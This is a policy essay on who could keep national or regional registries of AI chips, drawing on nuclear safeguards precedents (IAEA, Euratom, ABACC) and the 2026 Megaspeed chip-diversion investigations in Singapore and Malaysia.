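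States without nuclear weapons have less room to restrict inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, a state that needs unusual limits on access must promptly work out with the IAEA how inspectors can still do their job. The IAEA's director general then reports the arrangement to the Board of Governors, so other governments at least learn that the limits exist. Under a similar rule in a chip agreement, national inspectors with security clearances could count the chips in a military data center, and the international body would receive the total, or at least a notice that the site was excluded. Military planners may object even to sharing the total, because it would reveal roughly how much computing power the military has.

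### Five possible homes

No existing agency was designed for this work. The table compares a new agency with four existing ones that could take it on, using American and British examples.

| Candidate | Existing powers | What its staff know | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control office (BIS) | Licensing, demands for records, penalties | Chip ratings, supply chains, smuggling | Its rules are part of trade negotiations |
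| Customs (US Customs and Border Protection) | Searches at the border, import records | Shipping papers, false declarations | It is under pressure to keep goods moving |
| Energy regulator (Ofgem) | Powers over energy companies, not their customers | Grid connections, power use | Few, apart from pressure to connect new sites quickly |
| AI institute (UK AI Security Institute) | None by statute over data centers | AI models, and what it takes to train them | It needs the goodwill of AI developers, and its department promotes AI |
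| New agency | Whatever the law provides | Nothing until it hires people | Few at first |

BIS would start with a large advantage. It already collects customer and shipment data, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that it can impose a license requirement just by notifying a company that particular items pose too great a risk. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China also requires exporters to list intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

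But the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) change with American policy toward China. In the January rule, BIS replaced a presumption that it would deny licenses for certain chips with case-by-case review. In September 2025 it had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, but about six weeks later it suspended that change for a year, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, and the commerce secretary can add countries to the five that need licenses after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

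This is acceptable for an office that carries out foreign policy, but it would be a serious problem for a registry, because the count should not depend on how the trade talks are going. One condition of the January rule in the Federal Register limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. Suppose a chipmaker reports 100,000 American sales, which would allow it to ship 50,000 chips to China. If 20,000 of the chips reported as American sales actually went abroad, the limit should be 40,000. A registry would be the natural way to find this out, but an office under pressure to approve sales would have little reason to look.

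The same rule is fairly strict about a smaller conflict of interest. An outside laboratory must test the chips before export, and PolicyRisk notes that the laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale. A registry authority should have to meet a similar standard.

The other existing agencies have narrower problems. Customs doesn't track chips after they leave the port, and never handles those made and installed in the same country. Ofgem could identify buildings that use a lot of power but has no experience with what is inside them. The AI Security Institute understands the reasons for counting chips, but it tests new models largely by agreement with the companies that make them. If it also fined those companies, some might become less willing to let it test their models.

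The United States has a precedent for replacing an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1975, when the government split it into two agencies, according to the NRC's *Module 3*. The NRC took over regulation, and most of the promotional work eventually went to the Department of Energy.

A compromise may be more realistic than a new agency. The 2018 guide recommends one authority for all safeguards work, but the 2021 guidelines allow several if each has clear duties. The United States could keep the database at BIS, which already has much of the data, and have inspectors from outside the Commerce Department count the chips. Congress would have to pass a law in either case, since BIS has little authority over chips that never leave the country.

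### When the state owns the data center

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund. When it launched in May 2025, its chairman was Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the prime minister and the fund's chairman. Placing the authority in the prime minister's office, as the IAEA guide suggests, would make it less independent here, because the inspectors would report to the chairman of the company they inspect.

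Even without such a direct link, the usual penalties work badly on a state company. Suppose the authority finds 400 unregistered chips at a cloud company owned by the finance ministry and fines it $10 million. The company pays the treasury, its profits fall by $10 million, and the treasury receives a smaller dividend, so the fine only moves money within the state. If the company made a loss that year, the ministry might cover the fine.

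Penalties on people would work better, such as a ban on managing a registered data center for anyone who signs a false report. The authority could also refuse the company new chips. Either way, the minister who owns the company must not appoint the head of the authority or hear the company's appeal. In many countries, parliament could make the appointment and the courts could hear the appeal. In a monarchy where one person ultimately controls the company, the regulator and the judges' appointments, no domestic arrangement would be enough. Foreign inspectors could still use the authority's reports as a list of what to count, but they would have to do much more of the counting themselves.

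### The minister who wants investment

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology looks for investors to build data centers in its AI Growth Zones, and the AI Security Institute is part of the same department. Malaysia's trade ministry also combines promotion with control. Combining these roles is probably more common than state ownership and harder to notice, because it can cause trouble even when everyone acts honestly.

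A minister might spend a year persuading a foreign company to build a site for 50,000 chips. Suppose that two weeks before the contract is signed, inspectors at the company's first, smaller site find 600 chips that are not in the registry. The company says this is a clerical error, and it may well be. The inspectors want to close the hall for two days and scan everything. The minister's office doesn't order them to stop, but asks whether the scan could wait until next month. By then, someone could have moved the chips or forged paperwork for them.

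One remedy is to move the authority to another ministry. The IAEA guide gives the example of a government that moved its nuclear authority from the ministry of trade and energy, which was close to the nuclear industry, to the environment ministry. For chips, the new ministry would need to have no large data centers or investment targets of its own, which may rule out defense, science and finance. If moving the authority is politically impossible, the law could at least let its director order inspections without anyone's approval and require any request to delay one to be in writing. A minister's office might not send such a request if parliament could read it later.

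### Is a separate authority worth the trouble?

The case against a new body is practical. Customs already records imports, BIS already checks buyers, and a third agency would ask the same companies for much of the same information. People who understand AI hardware are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than a government can. If a small independent authority could not tell a working chip from a dummy, it might be worse than a capable unit in the wrong ministry.

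A registry authority could reduce duplicate forms fairly easily by taking import entries directly from customs, so that companies file them only once. The 2018 guide describes countries where the nuclear authority has written agreements with customs, the foreign ministry and universities that set out who supplies what. Duplicate checks are part of the system's purpose, because two offices with separate sources can catch each other's mistakes.

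Staffing is a real problem, but the authority may need only a small staff. The five national authorities surveyed in the guide each had between two and five operational staff for safeguards work. In the busiest, five people who spent about 60 percent of their time on safeguards kept track of more than 21,000 batches and carried out about 15 national inspections a year. A country with 50 companies like Tarn Data would have about 540,000 chips. At 14 reports per company, its authority would receive 700 reports a year, or about three per working day. Sending two inspectors to each of the companies' 100 sites for two days a year would take 400 working days, or about four full-time inspectors once travel and paperwork are included.

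Most of this work is careful counting and does not require AI researchers, but testing a chip's cryptographic identity and tracing the owners of a shell company do require specialists. The authority could hire outside laboratories to test chips, subject to the rule about financial stakes. McKernon and colleagues warn against outsourcing much more than that. American aviation regulators let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft, and investigators later blamed shortcomings in that certification for failures and crashes. McKernon and colleagues also argue that running a registry is how a government acquires technical staff.

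A yearly fee of $20 per chip would raise $10.8 million from those 540,000 chips, and the income would grow with the industry. But if one company owned most of a country's chips, it would pay most of the inspectors' salaries, so the fee should be a legal obligation that the company cannot bargain over. The extra cost of separation seems small compared with the price of the chips, and the case for separation is strongest where the state owns data centers or is competing hard to attract them.

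### What independence cannot do

Legal independence protects an authority from companies and ordinary political pressure. It protects much less against a government that has decided to cheat, because the government can usually change the law, appoint new leaders, cut the budget or decline to enforce the authority's orders. For example, it can withhold the police that inspectors need when a site refuses them entry.

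Independent agencies are vulnerable to political interference even when nobody is hiding anything. In June 2025 President Trump removed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the removal was without cause and contrary to existing law. The dispute did not concern safeguards, but it shows that a fixed term may do little to protect an official whom the head of government wants to remove.

Nuclear agreements don't rely on the national system being independent. Article 7 of Iran's agreement with the IAEA has the Government of Iran keep the accounts. An independent authority would make its accounts of companies more believable, but the IAEA would still have to take its own measurements.

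Independence can make cheating harder. Suppose a government wants 5,000 imported chips for a secret project. If the ministry in charge of the project also keeps the registry, a single instruction can keep the chips off it. If the authority is separate, the government has to deceive its inspectors, replace its head or keep the inspectors out. Deceiving the inspectors is risky, and replacing the head attracts attention, particularly if the chip agreement requires the government to notify the international body and give its reasons. The easiest option is to keep inspectors out by classifying the site, which governments often do for legitimate reasons. If the law gave the authority no right to enter classified sites, its inspectors could work honestly for years without finding the chips.

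## Could a regional body keep the accounts, as Euratom does?

A government has much less power over outside inspectors than over its own registry authority. In the European Union, some of the inspectors who check nuclear accounts work for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Their powers come from the 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed it, and Euratom now has the same 27 members as the EU.

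The safeguards chapter of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) puts the first duties on operators. Anyone who runs a plant that uses nuclear material must describe the plant to the Commission, keep operating records and produce them. Operators report directly to the Commission and tell their own government what they have sent.

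The Commission recruits the inspectors. It must consult a government only before an inspector's first assignment in that country. Inspectors then have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to see. The government may send an official along, as long as the official doesn't delay them. If somebody opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If that is too slow, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

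The treaty lists four penalties for companies, in order of severity:

- a warning
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance
- up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the government choose together
- the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

The list of sanctions contains no fines. Withdrawing nuclear material is legally easier than it sounds, because the treaty makes the Community the formal owner of plutonium and enriched uranium under its safeguards. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the Court orders otherwise. If a government tolerates a violation, the Commission can give that government a deadline and then take it to the Court. Any other member state can also bring the case, so it does not depend on the Commission's willingness to pursue it.

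Euratom's checks differ slightly from the IAEA's. The Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts material from the use its holder declared, and the safeguards chapter of the Euratom Treaty forbids it to discriminate between uses. A declared military use is therefore not a violation in itself. The safeguards also do not cover material that is being specially processed for defense, or that has gone to a military establishment under an operational plan after that processing. This matters mainly for France, the only member with nuclear weapons.

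### What operators file

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which took effect on 6 July 2025 and replaced a 2005 regulation. The European Commission (2025) explains that a 2022 evaluation found the old rules successful but gradually less effective, mostly because technology and the industry had changed. The new regulation eases the burden on holders of small amounts of nuclear material and requires builders of complex plants to plan for inspection at the design stage. Operators use the old formats for accounting reports until the new ones apply on 16 October 2028.

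If batch 1112583 reached a fuel plant in the EU on 3 March, the operator would have to report it to the Commission by 15 April. The IAEA's deadline is 15 days later, which gives the Commission time to check the figures first. Operators file every month, even when nothing has changed, and take a physical inventory every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between counts.

Several other provisions would suit chips. An operator must send a preliminary declaration of a major new plant as soon as it has settled the main design options, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. A similar rule would cover data centers that have no chips yet, which a chip registry misses. When a foreign company controls a plant, the local management must meet the obligations, so under the same rule an American cloud company could not refer the Commission to its headquarters.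 Brokers who never handle the material must keep their records, including the names of the parties and the destination, for at least five years after a contract expires. A government can also combine holders of tiny amounts into one account and report for all of them, which would work for university departments with a few chips each.

The rules also require operators to report uranium that carries conditions set by foreign suppliers, using a code for the cooperation agreement it arrived under. Because plants mix uranium from different suppliers, the Commission needs rules for dividing the conditions among the products. A chip registry could use a similar code for chips that came with American license conditions, and it would not need rules for mixtures because chips remain separate items.

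### Two inspectorates in one plant

Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons have a joint agreement with the IAEA, INFCIRC/193, which came into force in February 1977. Both organizations inspect the same plants. Under the agreement, they had to cooperate and avoid unnecessary duplication, but their work overlapped because the IAEA still had to reach its own conclusions and Euratom was already providing level II assurance.

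IAEA inspectors watched Euratom inspectors work at some plants and formed joint teams with them at others. In their 1995 article *Safeguards in the European Union*, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, both IAEA safeguards officials, say the result was more inspection than the plants needed. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for laboratory analysis. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, and estimate that about half the total would have been enough. The two organizations were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

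INFCIRC/153 required the IAEA to avoid unnecessary duplication of a state's accounting and control work. On 28 April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, António Cardoso e Cunha, agreed on a New Partnership Approach. Its best-known principle was "one job, one person". For example, one inspector would weigh a container, and quality checks would allow both organizations to use the result. They would also plan inspections together, share laboratories, research and training, and replace inspectors with instruments where they could.

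Under the new plan, an ordinary reactor had one full check of its physical inventory and three shorter inspections each year. A single inspector from either organization could carry out the shorter inspections. Euratom could install and remove sealed cameras. A device on each camera recorded where it had been, and staff from both organizations reviewed the pictures together in Luxembourg.

The IAEA measures its effort in person-days of inspection. Mixed-oxide fuel, in the table below, contains plutonium as well as uranium.

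| Where | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixed-oxide fuel plant | About 650 | 330 | The plant was not fully operating |
| Another mixed-oxide fuel plant | About 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 expected later | More instruments planned |
| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 | None reported |
| All the states under INFCIRC/193 | About 3,000 | About 1,200 | Two large plants shut down |

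The total fell by 60 percent, but Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not separate the effect of the partnership from that of the two closures. The German plant is better evidence because it had a drop of 86 percent and no closure to explain it. The IAEA achieved that drop mainly by stopping inspections that its own criteria had never required and by sending one inspector to the interim visits, so sharing work with Euratom explains only part of it. The IAEA could then use the time elsewhere, including in the new states of the former Soviet Union.

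### Did the IAEA lean on the inspected?

During the NPT negotiations in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom safeguards amounted to self-inspection. The 1992 partnership revived the issue because the IAEA would now use the work of Euratom inspectors, whose employer answered to the inspected states. Those states supported the arrangement. In November 1993, a British minister told Parliament that his government attached "particular importance" to dividing up the inspection work (Hansard, 1993).

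Blix told the IAEA's Board in June 1992 that he expected member states to accept a genuine partnership with Euratom but not one "tantamount to a delegation" of the IAEA's tasks. Thorstensen and Chitumbo respond to the same concern by saying that the IAEA still does everything its criteria require and draws independent conclusions. They were defending their own department's work, and they mention that one surveillance system still lacked a device to reveal tampering. When a Euratom inspector makes an interim visit alone, the IAEA's conclusion depends on such devices and on Euratom's honesty.

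How serious this is depends on who might cheat. Cooley and Moran argue that the IAEA must assume national authorities would help their own government. This applies less well to Euratom, because a German government that wanted to divert plutonium would have to deceive or recruit inspectors who work for the Commission and come from many countries. But if the member states acted together, Euratom's assurance would be worth very little. France has little reason to worry about that, but a country outside the EU might.

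One can estimate how much protection a shared inspection would give. Suppose a regional inspector and an international one visit Tarn Data's site at Colne, where the registry lists 5,312 chips. The international inspector picks 300 serial numbers, the regional inspector finds and scans those chips, and the international inspector then rescans a random 30 of them.

If 10 percent of the site's chips were missing and the regional inspector had falsely recorded all 300 as present, about 30 of the scans would be false, and the international inspector would have about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 1 percent were missing, about three scans would be false, and the chance would fall to 27 percent. The international inspector could therefore do a tenth of the scanning and still probably expose a large cover-up, but would probably miss a small one.

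### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil built the other regional model, which has no commission above the two governments. The two countries competed in nuclear technology, and until the 1990s their IAEA agreements did not cover all their nuclear material. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and in the mid-1980s their presidents began opening the programs to each other. A chronology from Nuclear Engineering International dates the first reciprocal inspections to their joint declaration of November 1990. In July 1991 they signed a treaty creating the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

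ABACC's secretariat opened in Rio de Janeiro in July 1992. According to *ABACC's System of Nuclear Material Accountancy* (Nicolás, 1998), the secretariat began to receive reports on all the nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil almost immediately. An agreement among the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so the two had been inspecting each other for several years before either joined.

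Argentine and Brazilian inspectors visit plants in each other's countries. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each country names two of the four members of the governing commission and supplies six of the secretariat's twelve officers. The two countries swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year.

The inspectors spend most of their working time at jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions. In 2024 it called on 55 of its 100 inspectors for 543 inspector-days in the field, an average of about ten days each. They carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check plant designs. The following year ABACC carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities.

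Using inspectors from the industry does not repeat South Korea's mistake here, because an Argentine engineer who finds a shortage in Brazil is not reporting her own boss. She also knows what a fuel plant looks like when it is running normally. The arrangement would transfer less well to data centers, because an employee of one cloud company would learn a good deal about a competitor from walking through its halls. A chip agency would do better to borrow inspectors from governments and universities.

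ABACC verifies what the national systems report but does not replace the national authorities. The treaty requires each country to keep a strong system of its own, and Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues insist in *Three Decades of ABACC* (2024) that ABACC is not a binational safeguards authority.

Its powers to respond are also weaker than Euratom's. Inspectors report their findings, the secretariat's permanent staff evaluate them, and the relevant national authority receives the conclusions. The secretariat takes any unresolved anomaly to the governing commission, which informs the country concerned. If a country has broken its commitments, the commission informs both governments, and that country must remedy the breach. Gonzalez and colleagues describe no penalties for companies and no court. The commission has two members from each country, so a vote along national lines would be a tie.

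For 2024, the secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement, so the published record provides little evidence of how the procedure would work in a real dispute. The IAEA also draws its own conclusions about both countries. Neither had an additional protocol in force at the end of 2024, so the IAEA could not draw its broader conclusion about undeclared material, regardless of how often the two countries had inspected each other.

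### A European registry

The EU could apply most of Euratom's accounting to chips, but it would need a different legal basis, because the Euratom Treaty covers only nuclear material. The most likely one is the EU's power to harmonize rules for its single market. It used that power for the Digital Services Act of 2022, under which the Commission can inspect the premises of the largest online platforms and fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. A chip regulation could similarly bind operators directly, without 27 national laws. Some governments might challenge it in court, arguing that the main purpose of counting chips is security rather than trade.

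Suppose the regulation survives, and Tarn Data's Ashby site is in Ireland and its Colne site is in the Netherlands. Each site would count as its own accounting area and report to the Commission every month. Tarn would file 24 monthly reports and two inventories a year, more than under the single-country scheme, but nearly all of the data could come straight from its inventory software.

In return, a single ledger would cover the June move of 512 chips. If Ireland and the Netherlands kept separate registries, the eight chips from the dropped server could be removed from the Irish one but not yet added to the Dutch one, and each authority might assume the other was looking for them. Under the regional system, the Commission's inspector could visit both sites and the carrier without asking a foreign government for help.

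The regulation could use data the EU already collects for its energy database to locate data centers, and it could require distributors to keep the records that Euratom requires of brokers. The Commission would also need to separate the registry from its officials who promote European AI and seek investors for large data centers, because moving the accounts from a national capital to Brussels does not remove that conflict of interest.

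Defense use would be harder to handle for chips than for nuclear material. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and all 27 have armed forces that may want AI chips, whereas only France has a nuclear weapons program to exempt. A chip can also pass from civilian to military use without leaving its rack. Euratom's rules for French plants that handle both civil and military material offer a partial solution, because the civil material stays in the accounts even when security limits inspectors' access. For chips, an operator could report a transfer to defense use, and the registry would then stop recording the chips' location but keep their serial numbers, so that a government could not gradually remove chips from the registry by moving them to defense use.

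### A Southeast Asian registry

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) decides by consensus. It has no executive that can give orders to companies and no court that can compel them to admit inspectors. Its members did not create a regional inspectorate for nuclear material either. Their 1995 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region relies on IAEA safeguards for routine checks, although members can request a fact-finding mission. In a thesis on nuclear control, Ozga (2001) found that states in regional negotiations repeatedly dropped measures they thought desirable, to protect their economic and political sovereignty. There is little reason to expect states to accept more regional control over data centers.

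A workable version would begin with matching national laws. Suppose four countries adopt the same list of chips, serial number format and requirement to scan chips on arrival. Their national authorities keep the registries and send a copy of every cross-border entry to a small joint secretariat, whose software pairs each departure with an arrival.

If one country reports 2,000 chips leaving for another and only 1,700 arrive, the secretariat sends both authorities the 300 missing serial numbers. It can't search a warehouse. The treaty could let inspectors from the other two countries join a count, but they would need the host country's permission and would be subject to its law.

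The secretariat's most useful power would be to report an unexplained gap to all the members after, say, 30 days, without waiting for a vote. If it needed consensus, the country with the missing chips could block the report. The members could also agree to tell the supplier. BIS considers how well a country cooperates when it decides on licenses, so telling the supplier could be a more effective threat than anything in ASEAN's own rules. But it would make the secretariat look like part of American export control, and some members would probably refuse for that reason.

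| Legal condition | Euratom | EU registry of chips | Southeast Asian registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that bind operators directly | Yes | Yes, with a new regulation | No, each state must pass a law |
| Inspectors who work for the regional body | Yes | Yes, if the regulation provides for them | No, unless a treaty creates them |
| A court that can enforce entry | EU Court of Justice | National courts, with review by EU courts | National courts, if national law allows |
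| Regional penalties for companies | Yes | Yes, probably fines | No |
| A way to take a member state to court | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement with an international inspectorate | Yes | None exists for chips | None exists for chips |

The Southeast Asian scheme has almost none of the features that make Euratom more than a shared database. It could still catch a smuggler who exploits the gap between two registries, provided each national authority does its work properly. If one of the four authorities never checks its operators' reports, the secretariat will be matching reliable data against unreliable data.

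### Which model suits two rivals?

ABACC's supporters have suggested using the same arrangement elsewhere. Its Argentine secretary, Antonio Oliveira, told IPS that it could help in the Middle East, between the two Koreas, or between India and Pakistan. None of these places has adopted it.

A common authority like Euratom is hard to imagine for the United States and China. It would need officials who could overrule both governments and a court that both would obey. Euratom's six founders were also former enemies, and Germany had occupied the other five within the previous 20 years. But by 1957 they were building a common market, and all but Luxembourg, whose army was tiny, had committed substantial forces to NATO. They accepted a common inspectorate as part of a much larger bargain.

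Under mutual inspection, neither side has to trust a neutral official, because its own inspectors do the counting. Those inspectors also have a strong motive to be thorough, which an international civil servant may lack. If an American inspector found 9,600 chips at a Chinese site that had registered 10,000, a tied vote in a joint commission would prevent a formal finding, but the US government would almost certainly learn of the 400 missing chips. It could then respond as it saw fit, for example by suspending its own limits.

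The staffing looks manageable. The earlier estimate for a national authority assumed two inspectors for two days at each of 100 sites, or 400 inspector-days a year, so a count in both countries would take 800. If each inspector worked about ten days a year, as in ABACC, that would require about 80 people. Larger sites and identity tests on the chips would raise the number, but it would still be small for two governments of that size.

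Access is a bigger obstacle. Argentina and Brazil put all their nuclear material under the common system, and neither had a nuclear arsenal to keep out of it. The United States and China would want to exclude their military data centers, and would be especially unwilling to admit each other's inspectors to them. Argentina and Brazil had also spent more than a decade building trust before they created ABACC, so the agency may be more a result of their reconciliation than a cause of it.

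If only the two powers inspected each other, other countries would have to take their word for the count, and each power might find it convenient to overlook something. Argentina and Brazil addressed this problem early by signing their agreement with the IAEA in December 1991, seven months before ABACC's secretariat began work. The United States and China could similarly add an international inspector to their teams, perhaps with the right to choose which serial numbers to check.

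## What could Malaysia and Singapore see of the chips on their territory?

A Southeast Asian secretariat could check national registries against each other only if the countries kept them, and in 2026 neither Malaysia nor Singapore did. That November, both governments faced questions about one company's very large purchases of AI chips.

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company with subsidiaries in Malaysia (Speedmatrix) and Indonesia (PT Megaspeed International). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts its reported purchases since 2023 at more than 136,000 Nvidia processors, as part of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of hardware. EconoTimes does not give a source for these figures, so they are unconfirmed, but they are plausible together. They imply a price of about $34,000 to $35,000 per chip, including any other equipment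 in the total, and an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. If the figures are right, Megaspeed bought about one in 150 of the advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

The statements that the American, Singaporean and Malaysian governments issued in November 2026 do not say where those chips are.

### Two investigations of one company

The American investigation came first. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation,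 though the statement announces no charges.

The request for indirect sales is the part most like a registry, because it covers chips that reached Megaspeed through server makers and distributors. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that the government may review a company's purchases through its supplier's records before contacting the company. But a registry would already have had these records, whereas investigators had to ask for them, for one buyer, at least four months into the inquiry.

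Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that police and customs suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations when they bought servers. The ministry describes the BIS visit of 24 June 2025 as a voluntary check and says Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed through it. Singapore had by then been investigating the company for about four months without knowing that the United States was too.

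The servers in the Singapore case had passed through the country to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then left Malaysia, contrary to what the buyers had declared. The police could not determine this from declarations made in Singapore, so they asked for records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up. In particular, they wanted information about Super Micro, the American server maker. The ministry says it asked the US authorities for help in July 2025 and several times from September, but received little.

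Super Micro disputes this. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* quotes the company as saying that it has responded to all of Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed was never its customer. Both accounts of the customers could be true, since the investigation covers several companies and another one may have bought the servers.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of any offense by Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations, but they warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role in the company. On 12 November the investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open, and none of the six had been in Singapore since it began.

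Singapore has had more success with other buyers. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offenses that include lying to server suppliers. Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) announced more charges on 13 November. The maximum prison term is 20 years. But these are fraud cases. Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so the police need a breach of Singapore's own law, such as a false statement to a supplier. If a company moves its chips without lying to anyone in Singapore, the police may have nothing to investigate.

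### The listing

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in the region to its Entity List. Foreign companies on the list need an American license to receive goods under US export rules, and BIS will review applications for these seven with a presumption of denial. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes BIS's reason, "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips to unauthorized users.

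Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List reflects a judgment about risk. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule neither states that a diversion occurred nor identifies the products or their intended recipients. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable American and local laws, according to Business Standard.

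The listing came 17 months after the visit in Singapore. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. The delay looks harder to defend if the company was diverting chips than if the agents had found nothing they could prove. The listing mainly stops new purchases and does not show where Megaspeed's existing chips are.

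### Who held which records?

*Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, owned by the Malaysian company YTL. Renting chips to a Chinese company in this way was apparently legal in most cases until the American rule of November 2026, so the report alone does not establish a violation. The reported arrangement involves a landlord, a tenant and a customer in at least two countries, and the table shows what each would normally know about it.

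| Party | Records it would normally have | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sales to server makers, distributors and direct buyers | Where a chip went after delivery |
| Server maker or distributor | The buyer, the delivery address, the buyer's declarations | Whether the buyer kept the servers |
| Speedmatrix, as importer and tenant | Deliveries, serial numbers, rack positions, customers | Whether its own account is true |
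| YTL, as landlord | The lease, power use, deliveries to the building | Which chips are in the racks and who uses them |
| Singapore | Company filings, transit declarations | What happened after the servers reached Malaysia |
| Malaysia | Company filings, data center approvals, customs entries | How many chips each site has and who uses them |
| United States | Nvidia's sales records, export filings, results of its own checks | What is in a Malaysian data hall today |

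To determine whether the 136,000 chips have been diverted, investigators need to know which buildings they are in now. Megaspeed and its subsidiaries could tell them, but investigators can hardly rely on a suspect's word. Everyone else has only part of the information, and the parts are held in different countries.

A search in Indonesia shows what happens when investigators have only one of these parts. Police there searched PT Megaspeed's premises earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. A senior official, speaking anonymously, told The Straits Times that police found server racks, apparently never unpacked, but no AI chips (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). He alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and said investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet.

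This is one unnamed official's account, and it is hard to reconcile with the report of chips running in Johor, though the two could concern different chips. The private jet also seems unlikely to have carried large quantities, since an eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms and 10,000 chips in their servers would weigh more than 160 tonnes. The empty racks could also belong to a project that never got its chips, so they are evidence of missing chips only if somebody can show that chips arrived. With an import record for that address, the police would have known how many serial numbers to ask about.

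The American rule lists PT Megaspeed under Malaysia, but on 24 November Malaysia's trade ministry replied that, according to the records of the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, the company is not a Malaysian entity and is neither a data center operator nor a tenant in the country. The authority therefore seems to have some record of tenants as well as operators, which would be a useful start for a registry.

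Malaysian officials had also been inside data centers occupied by Speedmatrix. Tan's newspaper, The Business Times, reports that the ministry called these visits routine monitoring. But without a list of the chips that should be there, an official can't tell whether a thousand of them are missing.

### What Malaysia requires

Malaysia's existing rule requires a permit for the export, transit or transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The rule almost certainly began in July 2025. The Jakarta Post gives that date in a story from the Malaysian newspaper The Star, and a separate Reuters story, in AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), also dates the controls to 2025. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* is the same story as The Jakarta Post's but gives July 2026, which looks like an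 editing error.

Malaysia's permit rule records only the chips that honest exporters send abroad, since smugglers will not apply for permits. The permits do not record how many chips enter the country, so Malaysia cannot use them to work out how many should remain.

On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix because, if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers, he could not see which law to use. Later in the month he said verification of the company was under way with other agencies, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. Under a registration law, officials could have asked Speedmatrix for a list of its chips from the beginning and compared it with the racks, without first having to suspect an illegal export.

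The minister announced such a duty on the same day. Companies that want to build data centers would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia makes) they will bring in. Data centers would also report their electricity use and how many GPUs they import. The government intends to put these requirements into law. The Digital Ministry is drafting a data center bill, which it expects to present to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves.

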